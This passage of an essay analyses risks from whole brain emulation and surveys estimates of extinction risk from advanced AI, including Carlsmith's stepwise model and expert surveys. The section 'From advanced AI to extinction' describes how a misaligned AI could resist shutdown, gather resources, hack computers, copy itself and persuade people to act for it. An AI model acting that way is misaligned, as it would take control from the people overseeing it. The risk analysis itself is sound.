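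Most of the copies would come out damaged. The greater danger is a change that raises the test score but weakens the emulation's concern for other people, which is harder to measure than intelligence. If each round of selection had a 10% chance of changing the emulation's values without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such change after ten rounds would be about 65%. Many of these changes would be harmless, but by the time a harmful one became obvious, the emulation might be better at hiding it than its makers were at finding it. The volunteers may also be a problem, since someone willing to create and delete hundreds of damaged versions of themselves is probably not a typical person.

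Shulman argues that competition would lead groups to adopt alterations even when these increased the risk of insanity, if a small gain in productivity would let a group expand enormously and falling behind would leave it unable to pay for its computers. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a workshop summary, reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, who wondered what would happen if sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some other advantage.

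A mind could also change without anyone intending it. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sedatives impair memory, and variation in a single gene can measurably affect how someone thinks. If researchers got the brain's learning rules slightly wrong, an emulation might behave normally at first and then gradually turn into someone else. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* warns that uploading a person might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

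Developers could reduce these risks by leaving long intervals between rounds, so that the improved emulation had time to study what had changed, and by giving unmodified copies the power to stop the process. But a developer who took these precautions would fall behind one who did not, so they would have to apply to everyone capable of altering an emulation. That would be easier to arrange if only one organisation had the technology, but that organisation would have enormous power, and other governments would have good reason to steal the technology or destroy it.

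### War and stolen computers

The emulations Hanson describes might all live in a few giant cities. Baum notes in Scientific American that a few large bombs could then kill all of them in a war. Humans elsewhere might survive the bombs, but they would lose the workers who by then ran most of the economy, perhaps including the farms and power stations.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. A thief who breaks into a data centre today gains computing power, but a thief with emulation software would also gain a workforce, which could include experts in breaking into other data centres.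 A government that feared this might attack a rival's computers first, and if both sides had nuclear weapons, the conflict could escalate.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulations would, broadly speaking, be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower processors would make their impact more gradual. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that all the AI processors expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, at no more than about five times human speed. Someone who stole 1% of those processors could therefore run 50. If the world had a thousand times as much computing capacity when the first emulation appeared, the same theft would yield 50,000. With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there are more emulations at the start. A larger first generation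 would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

Their advice on whether to publish the technology depends on computer security. Openness makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but it may make emulation more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, because anyone who stole the hardware would already have the software. They thought some arguments suggested that computers can be kept secure, and tentatively recommended open research and open-source code. But nobody can take back published code if computers turn out to be insecure, whereas a group that keeps its code private can release it later. Better computer security would help in either case without bringing emulation any closer.

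### The state of emulation research

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have known how they connect for nearly four decades. The most advanced model of the animal reproduces its basic movements, but the strengths of its synapses are fixed, so it cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for a brain emulation requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, different types of cells, and activity on the timescale of single nerve impulses, but it does not require learning.

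In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. But Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the project as "still very much a work-in-progress". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, and that the result seemed to lack anything like a spinal cord.

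The brain model came from a 2024 study by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. It is impressive that such a crude model could produce even simple behaviours, but it ignores most of the differences between cells.

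A video of a walking fly is also weak evidence that its brain is working properly. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton attached a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly and trained it to move the body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a fly walk, the walking may come mostly from the training. The same caution applies to the videos that followed the release of a more complete map in September 2026. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and enthusiasts soon used it to play video games. Mineault checked the code for several of these demonstrations and found that most did not show a complete path from the fly's senses to its movements. One developer admitted that he had trained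 his on a single song and that it barely used its visual input.

Emulations of larger brains are much further away. The table combines Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for small animals, a Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse, as reported by Asimov Press, and the 2026 memo's figures for scanning a human brain.

| Animal | Neurons | What exists now | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | Complete wiring diagram and models of some behaviours | Low hundreds of millions of dollars for a faithful emulation |
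| Mouse | 70 million | Wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex | $7 billion to $21 billion for a complete wiring diagram |
| Human | 86 billion | Wiring diagram of about one cubic millimetre | $4 billion to $100 billion for the scan alone |

Almost all of the estimated cost for a mouse brain is for people to correct errors in the automated tracing of neurons, at $100 to $300 per neuron. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that rate a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. AI is quickly getting better at this work, so the estimates could soon be out of date. The lower figure for a human scan depends on swelling the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under cheap optical microscopes. Nobody has yet combined the fastest microscopes with the best tissue preparation.

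The other main problem, recording what neurons do, will be harder to solve with money. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the wiring diagrams researchers can reconstruct and the much smaller amount of neural activity they can record. Recording methods have improved about a hundredfold in 25 years, according to the Allen Institute, but no one has recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single neurons. Studying learning is harder still, because researchers would need to observe the same synapse repeatedly in a living brain to see how it changes over several days, and a detailed scan can be made only once.

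Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to brain emulation. The 2026 memo's author expects advanced AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and thinks human emulation is unlikely to come first. Even with help from superintelligent AI, the author estimates, the physical work of scanning and testing would take about another year, or longer if experiments failed. If AI does come first, mass displacement and wars between superorganisms could happen only in a world that AI had already transformed. But emulation research could have an effect much earlier, by changing how quickly AI develops.

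### Partial emulations and advanced AI

Researchers will probably emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate a person. For example, they might work out how the cortex learns new concepts while still knowing little about hormones, sleep or the deep brain structures that make people care about one another. These partial emulations could be very useful to companies that build AI, because a machine can be capable with only some of the brain's mechanisms. They would not be enough to reproduce a trustworthy human mind, which needs nearly all of those mechanisms. An emulation project that stopped halfway might therefore speed up advanced AI without producing an emulated person who could help make it safe.

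Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make this worse. A team that didn't understand some part of the brain could train an artificial network to do the same job. The whole system might work well, but each replacement would make it less human. Secrecy is not a very promising solution either. Scanning one brain in a year would take an estimated 1,500 to 4,000 workers at peak, and some of them would very likely change employers.

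Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less worried about this when they discussed it at the 2019 workshop. According to Wiley, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because one can copy neurons without understanding intelligence, as Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed in 2008. But researchers can't copy a brain perfectly at the first attempt. They have to find out why a model fails and which details they can leave out, and they learn something about how the brain works each time. Their tools would also let others study small pieces of the brain in detail.

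So far, emulation research seems to speed up AI only slightly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. But this is an average over early research, and researchers close to emulating a human brain would know far more about intelligence than anyone does today.

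Some parts of neuroscience may also help AI safety more than they help AI development. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, defends connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. According to a reader's summary of the argument, wiring diagrams should explain more about the brain's system of rewards and motives than about its methods of learning. Byrnes wants researchers to reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, because AI developers could use its learning methods. But knowing how a brain produces compassion could help people design AI systems that have something similar.

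Marblestone and Payne make a related case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Present brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers, which improves the systems' behaviour but may not change whatever goals lie behind it. Mapping the deep structures first would probably do more for safety than starting with the cortex. The risk is that better microscopes and faster tracing software work as well on the cortex as on the deep structures, and funders may not be able to tell in advance who will benefit from which discoveries.

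### Whether emulations could make AI safer

The best argument for emulation research is that human minds are at least familiar. Salamon's talk presents emulations as a platform for developing safe AI. An emulated researcher would start with human values, and colleagues could test her repeatedly from the same saved state. She could also think faster. Salamon says that a country four years ahead of its rivals, with emulations running a thousand times as fast as humans, would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design careful safety measures.

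The first emulations would be much slower than this, if the 2026 memo is right that they could run at no more than about five times human speed. Four years would then give each emulation 20 years of working time. That would still be valuable, but at $40,000 an hour for each emulation, the country might do better to hire more human researchers. A thousandfold speed-up would require far better hardware, which AI developers could use too. The lead would also help only if the country used it to work on safety. Salamon acknowledges that emulation is not a stable stopping point, because emulated researchers could design advanced AI faster than humans can.

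In this plan, Salamon was least certain that emulations could come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all also speed up brain-like AI. Byrnes reports that people who worry about AI have traditionally regarded emulation before advanced AI as desirable but unrealistic. At the 2019 workshop, Tallinn doubted that emulation would let humans keep up with AI for long, and compared it to helping horses compete with cars.

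Someone could prefer a world in which emulations came first and still not want to fund them. The money might mainly speed up AI, or it might do more good elsewhere, depending on which preparations need the most time. A theory of how to make AI safe may take decades and be impossible to rush, or the laws and institutions for emulations may need decades of political work. Early funding also does the most good where other people are likely to notice the danger too late. Governments might start preparing for emulations without much encouragement, because thousands of microscopes scanning a human brain would be hard to miss, whereas a sudden improvement in AI software could give them very little time.

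### Testing the sign of the effect

For most safety measures, the main uncertainty is how much they help. For emulation research, we do not even know whether it helps at all. Suppose a programme has a chance q of success, that success lowers the probability of extinction by b percentage points, and that failure raises it by h points. The expected reduction in risk is

q × b − (1 − q) × h,

which is positive only if q is greater than h ÷ (b + h). If success cuts the risk by 10 points and failure adds 1 point, the programme helps only if its chance of success is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a 20% chance, it lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average. With a 5% chance, it raises the risk by 0.45 points, even though success would do ten times as much good as failure would do harm.

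| Reduction if it succeeds (points) | Increase if it fails (points) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, and it is easy to overestimate q, the chance of success. Success requires that an emulation works, that it arrives before advanced AI, and that it belongs to people who will use it to improve safety. If the chances of these three things are 30%, 20% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance of success is 3%. If success would then lower extinction risk by 10 percentage points, the programme would be justified only if failure raised that risk by less than about 0.3 points.

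The benefit could also be smaller than it looks. A project that succeeds passes through the same partial emulations as one that fails, so it may also add 1 point of risk. That would raise the required chance of success from 9% to 10%. Separately, if emulations lower the risk from AI by 10 points but add 4 points through war, displacement or altered minds, the net benefit is 6 points and the required chance is 14%.

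*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* attempts a more detailed estimate for an extra $100 million of funding. The author thinks emulations would matter only if governments agreed to halt AI development and emulations arrived before the agreement collapsed. The money would bring emulations forward by 0.3 months. Suppose they would take T months to build after the halt began, and the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts until month T but fails in the next Δ months is about

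h × Δ × e^(−hT).

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ ÷ (e × T). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, it is 0.9%, which the author reduces to 0.3% because h is unlikely to be exactly 1/T. The author gives a 1% chance that the world halts AI and that emulations are useful, and assumes that having them in time would lower the risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk reduction of about 3 in a million.

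Multiplying this reduction in risk by the $3.4 quadrillion loss in the worked example gives a benefit of about $10 billion, a hundred times the cost. The author still considers spending on this scale a poor use of money compared with other ways of reducing risk. The estimate also leaves out the fact that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by a day. If an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of extinction by only 0.11 percentage points, losing one day raises it by 3 in a million, which cancels the benefit. Many people who worry about AI think an extra year would lower the risk by much more than that, so they should expect this spending to do more harm than good.

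Baum considers slowing down the fields on which emulation depends, but thinks their benefits, including for medicine, probably outweigh the risks in the near term. A narrower option is for governments to slow only the neuroscience that would help AI developers most, such as reverse-engineering the cortex's learning methods, while letting researchers continue to map the systems that produce motives and social behaviour.

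### Estimating the risk from emulations

Shulman and Baum explain how emulations could cause extinction, but neither estimates how likely it is. The 2026 memo estimates how much an investment would change the overall risk, and Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions depend on how secure computers turn out to be. None of these sources gives a value for p, the probability in the argument's first premise. Calling p "non-negligible" because the scenarios are plausible would repeat the mistake of the laser array.

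The $30 billion programme in the worked example, which removes a tenth of the risk, breaks even if the probability of extinction from emulations is about 1 in 11,300. That probability is the chance that emulations arrive during the period concerned, multiplied by the chance that they then cause extinction. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the chance of extinction after arrival has to be at least 1 in 1,130, or about 0.09%. Given how little anyone knows about a society of copyable minds, I am not confident that the true figure is lower. But this is a judgement about scenarios, with no past cases to check it against, and someone who thinks AI will determine humanity's future before emulations arrive could reasonably put the chance of arrival far below 10%.

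An estimate of p is hardly necessary for a smaller programme. A $100 million programme would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million, so almost any real benefit would justify it. But even a slight increase in risk would outweigh the money spent. If the programme raised the probability of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be $340 billion, or 3,400 times the budget. It would therefore be better to start with measures that are unlikely to speed up either emulation or AI, such as securing data centres, agreeing on tests for claims that someone has emulated an animal, and deciding who would have the right to copy, alter or delete an emulated person.

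## How likely extinction is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Estimates of the extinction risk from advanced AI range from less than one in a million to 50% or more, and they are much easier to find than estimates of the risk from emulations. The AI estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. For example, extinction by 2100 must be less likely than either extinction or a permanent loss of human control at any time. But people who answer the same question also disagree enormously, and there are no past cases that could settle the matter.

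### From advanced AI to extinction

The danger usually begins with training, because developers cannot write "be good to people" into a program. Instead, they reward behaviour they like and hope that the system acquires the goal behind it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) give several reasons why this could fail ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction). People do not know exactly what they value, so developers have to reward something that only approximates it. A system that pursues the approximation hard enough may produce results nobody wanted. For example, a company that paid programmers by the line would get very long programs. Even with the right rewards, the system might acquire a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, because a system can be very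 good at pursuing almost any goal.

A wrong goal that is only a nuisance in a weak system could be dangerous in a very capable one, because most long-term goals are easier to achieve with more energy, computers and money, and hard to achieve after someone has switched the system off. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect a very capable system to protect itself and gather resources whatever its ultimate goal. A conflict over electricity or raw materials would be enough to make it dangerous, even if it were not conscious and hated no one.

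People might give the system control voluntarily. A firm that lets AI make its decisions saves time and money, so its competitors have to do the same, and eventually no firm can put slow human managers back in charge without falling behind. Or the system might take control by breaking into computers, running copies of itself on them, and persuading people to act for it.

Humans could survive losing control to an AI system, as many animals survive in a world that humans run. For everyone to die, the system would have to kill people deliberately, perhaps because they might build a rival, or take so much of the Earth's land and energy that people could not survive. This might not happen immediately, because a system that still relied on human workers to maintain its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive until it had robots to do the work.

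Critics complain that this last step lacks detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it might make new organisms itself in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that such work depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. This is a good reason to expect a first attempt to fail, but a weaker reason to expect failure from a system that already controlled many laboratories and could keep trying. Still, killing all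 8.3 billion people is much harder than killing most of them, since some live in very remote places and others would isolate themselves.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put a probability on an account of this kind. He divided it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true.

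| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of all the claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
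| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to get a risk of about 5%. By 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, which did not require large changes to the six figures. If each were 10 points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product would be 12.7%. If each were 10 points lower, it would be 1.6%. Nobody can estimate any of these figures to within 10 points, so the method cannot be used to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 12%.

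Dividing the argument into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it can also bias the answer. A long list makes any conclusion look unlikely unless the person estimating each step assumes that all the earlier ones have already happened. The 40% in the fifth row, for example, is the chance of disempowerment after AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage, which is much higher than the chance as judged today. The list also leaves out some routes to extinction, such as a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a virus. However, Carlsmith's total covers any existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, including those that humans survive, so it is higher than the chance of extinction by this route. If humans had an even chance of surviving disempowerment, that chance would be about 2.6%.

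In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years. This was an overall judgement, and Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The latest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. It asks them how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it also covers outcomes in which humans survive as powerless dependants.

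*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

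AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled, but medians move in jumps because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean rose by about two points.

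For expected value, the mean is more relevant than the median if one thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. But the mean also depends heavily on who replies. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about one in ten people answered. If everyone who didn't answer would have said zero, the mean would be about 2% and the median zero. The real bias is probably much smaller than that and could go either way. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, but researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

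The answers also depend on the wording, sometimes illogically. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a separate group how likely it was that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10%, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause it and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. The answers about timing were even stranger. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

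Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames the extinction question. When another group of researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This does not contradict AI Impacts' results, since someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about fake videos. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method. The 2023 medians for the different extinction questions were fairly close, at 5% to 10%. This shows only that the typical answer is stable, and it could still be wrong.

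### Estimates from inside the companies

People who work or have worked at AI companies have recently given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to a footnote in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow down.

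These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample of any group. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to join a safety team or give an interview like this.

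By late 2026 the 10% figure was also being widely repeated. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called it "not an unreasonable estimate" for the next decade but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with far less disagreement than among researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts. The models were very likely repeating what people had written, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of agreement among people who have heard the figure many times.

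### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events over the next year or two. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from both groups ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The participants then spent months discussing their reasons and hardly changed their minds.

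Some of the difference comes from who took part. The organisers recruited many experts through organisations that study existential risk, and few people choose that career if they consider the risk negligible. Superforecasters have learned to start from how often similar things have happened. Predictions of the end of the world have always failed, and new technologies usually take longer to change society than their inventors expect. Starting from past frequencies works well for elections and wars, but it may work badly for something without precedent.

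The institute studied the disagreement further in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the other group's was 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, such as an independent finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the best question they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. But when the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about how fast AI will transform the world.

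Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Although the experts did better, the institute found little relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

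A forecaster who underestimates AI's progress may underestimate the risk by less. If Carlsmith's first claim had been certain instead of 65% likely, his total would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.9%. But faster progress may also make the later steps more likely, because people have less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

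Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so 10% is not an estimate of extinction. Combining the two figures would also require a probability for each scenario, which the institute's panel has not supplied directly. The organisers asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it, as a note in *Introducing LEAP* explains. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

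Other surveys use an even lower threshold for harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. It defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths (about one in 8,300 people alive) or $100 billion in losses.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Median or single estimate |
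|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
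| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The probability of a house fire can be estimated from a long record of similar cases, but advanced AI has no such record. Comparing it with earlier technologies suggests that the risk is tiny, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals suggests that the risk is large. We have no evidence showing which comparison to use.

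Scientists can sometimes calculate a probability without past cases, for example by using the laws of motion to work out an asteroid's orbit. No accepted theory allows them to do this for the behaviour of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard estimates of extinction risk from such a machine as personal judgements expressed as numbers.

A good record can make a forecaster's judgement valuable, but records are almost useless for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster says that each new technology of a certain kind has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and another says 1 in 10,000. We would need to see about 300 such technologies cause no disaster before the evidence favoured the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps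 News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not resemble religious arguments. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 fails this test, because humanity would probably survive even if the estimate were correct.

The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, seems to have made up such a number. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that could have produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably invented it "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

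In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to correct mistakes. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning we do not know whether the true risk is zero. They prefer policies that make society more resilient whether or not the risk is real, such as better computer security, over restrictions on who may build AI.

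Their criticism is a strong objection to treating 5% or 10% as a measurement, but governments still have to judge probabilities. A government that spends nothing on prevention is acting as if the possible risk reduction were too small to be worth the money, and one that prefers resilience is acting as if resilience would be enough. These judgements are no better supported than the forecasts. It is fairer to ask how much a particular decision depends on the unknown probability, and some decisions depend on it very little.

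### Whether a lower bound is enough

Advocates of mitigation often reply that they need only a lower bound on the risk. If the $30 billion programme in the earlier example removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 1 in 11,300, so its benefits would exceed its cost whether the true risk was 1% or 20%.

The surveys alone cannot establish this lower bound, since many respondents in 2023 answered zero or close to it. But a sceptic who takes the other answers even slightly seriously will find it hard to stay below the break-even level of 1 in 11,300. Suppose she is 99% sure that the risk is zero and sees a 1% chance that the 2023 median of 5% is right. Her overall estimate is then 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is more than five times the break-even level. To get below that level, she would have to give the median less than a 0.18% chance of being right.

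This is persuasive only if the researchers' view deserves some weight. Otherwise, the person who proposed the laser array against aliens could also demand a 1% chance of being right. AI researchers have a better claim because the early steps in the argument concern things they can observe, such as how systems respond to rewards and how quickly they improve. Knowing how to train neural networks gives them no such advantage on the later steps, such as whether humanity could defend itself against these systems.

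A lower bound on the risk also does not show how much a measure would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply equally to the claim that a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, which nobody has measured either. And a lower bound justifies only cheap measures. If a restriction on AI cost $30 trillion instead of $30 billion, the risk would have to be about 9% for it to break even. The restriction would then be worth its cost on Ord's estimate of 10% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a lower bound of 1 in 2,000 would not help to choose between them.

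### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some sceptics argue that the risk is practically zero, perhaps because people could always switch the machines off. Even a very good argument like this might contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often much larger than the probability of extinction given in its conclusion.

A team of physicists calculated upper limits on the chance that ten years of operating the particle accelerator at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth. The limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on what the team assumed about how collisions would produce the dangerous particles. Kent points out that neither this team nor the one at CERN said how confident it was in its assumptions, so the limits are hard to interpret. If there were a 1% chance that the assumptions behind the lowest limit were wrong and the 1 in 100,000 limit was the right one,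 the combined limit would be about 1 in 10 million, which is 5,000 times the lowest limit.

The physicists were also wrong about what their results implied. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven team wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the team removed this and similar reassurances and accepted that further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the limits. Its revised calculations had meanwhile lowered the limits tenfold. Kent reports that the American government had relied partly on the original version when it authorised the experiments.

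Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total probability of catastrophe. The possibility that it is flawed contributes a thousandth of the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which can be far more than one in a billion.

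| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | About 1 in 1,000 |

In most rows, improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the result. Lowering the overall probability would require checking the argument again or finding a second one that does not share its assumptions. Kent notes that finding an independent argument was difficult even for the accelerator, because the evidence from cosmic rays relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case for safety.

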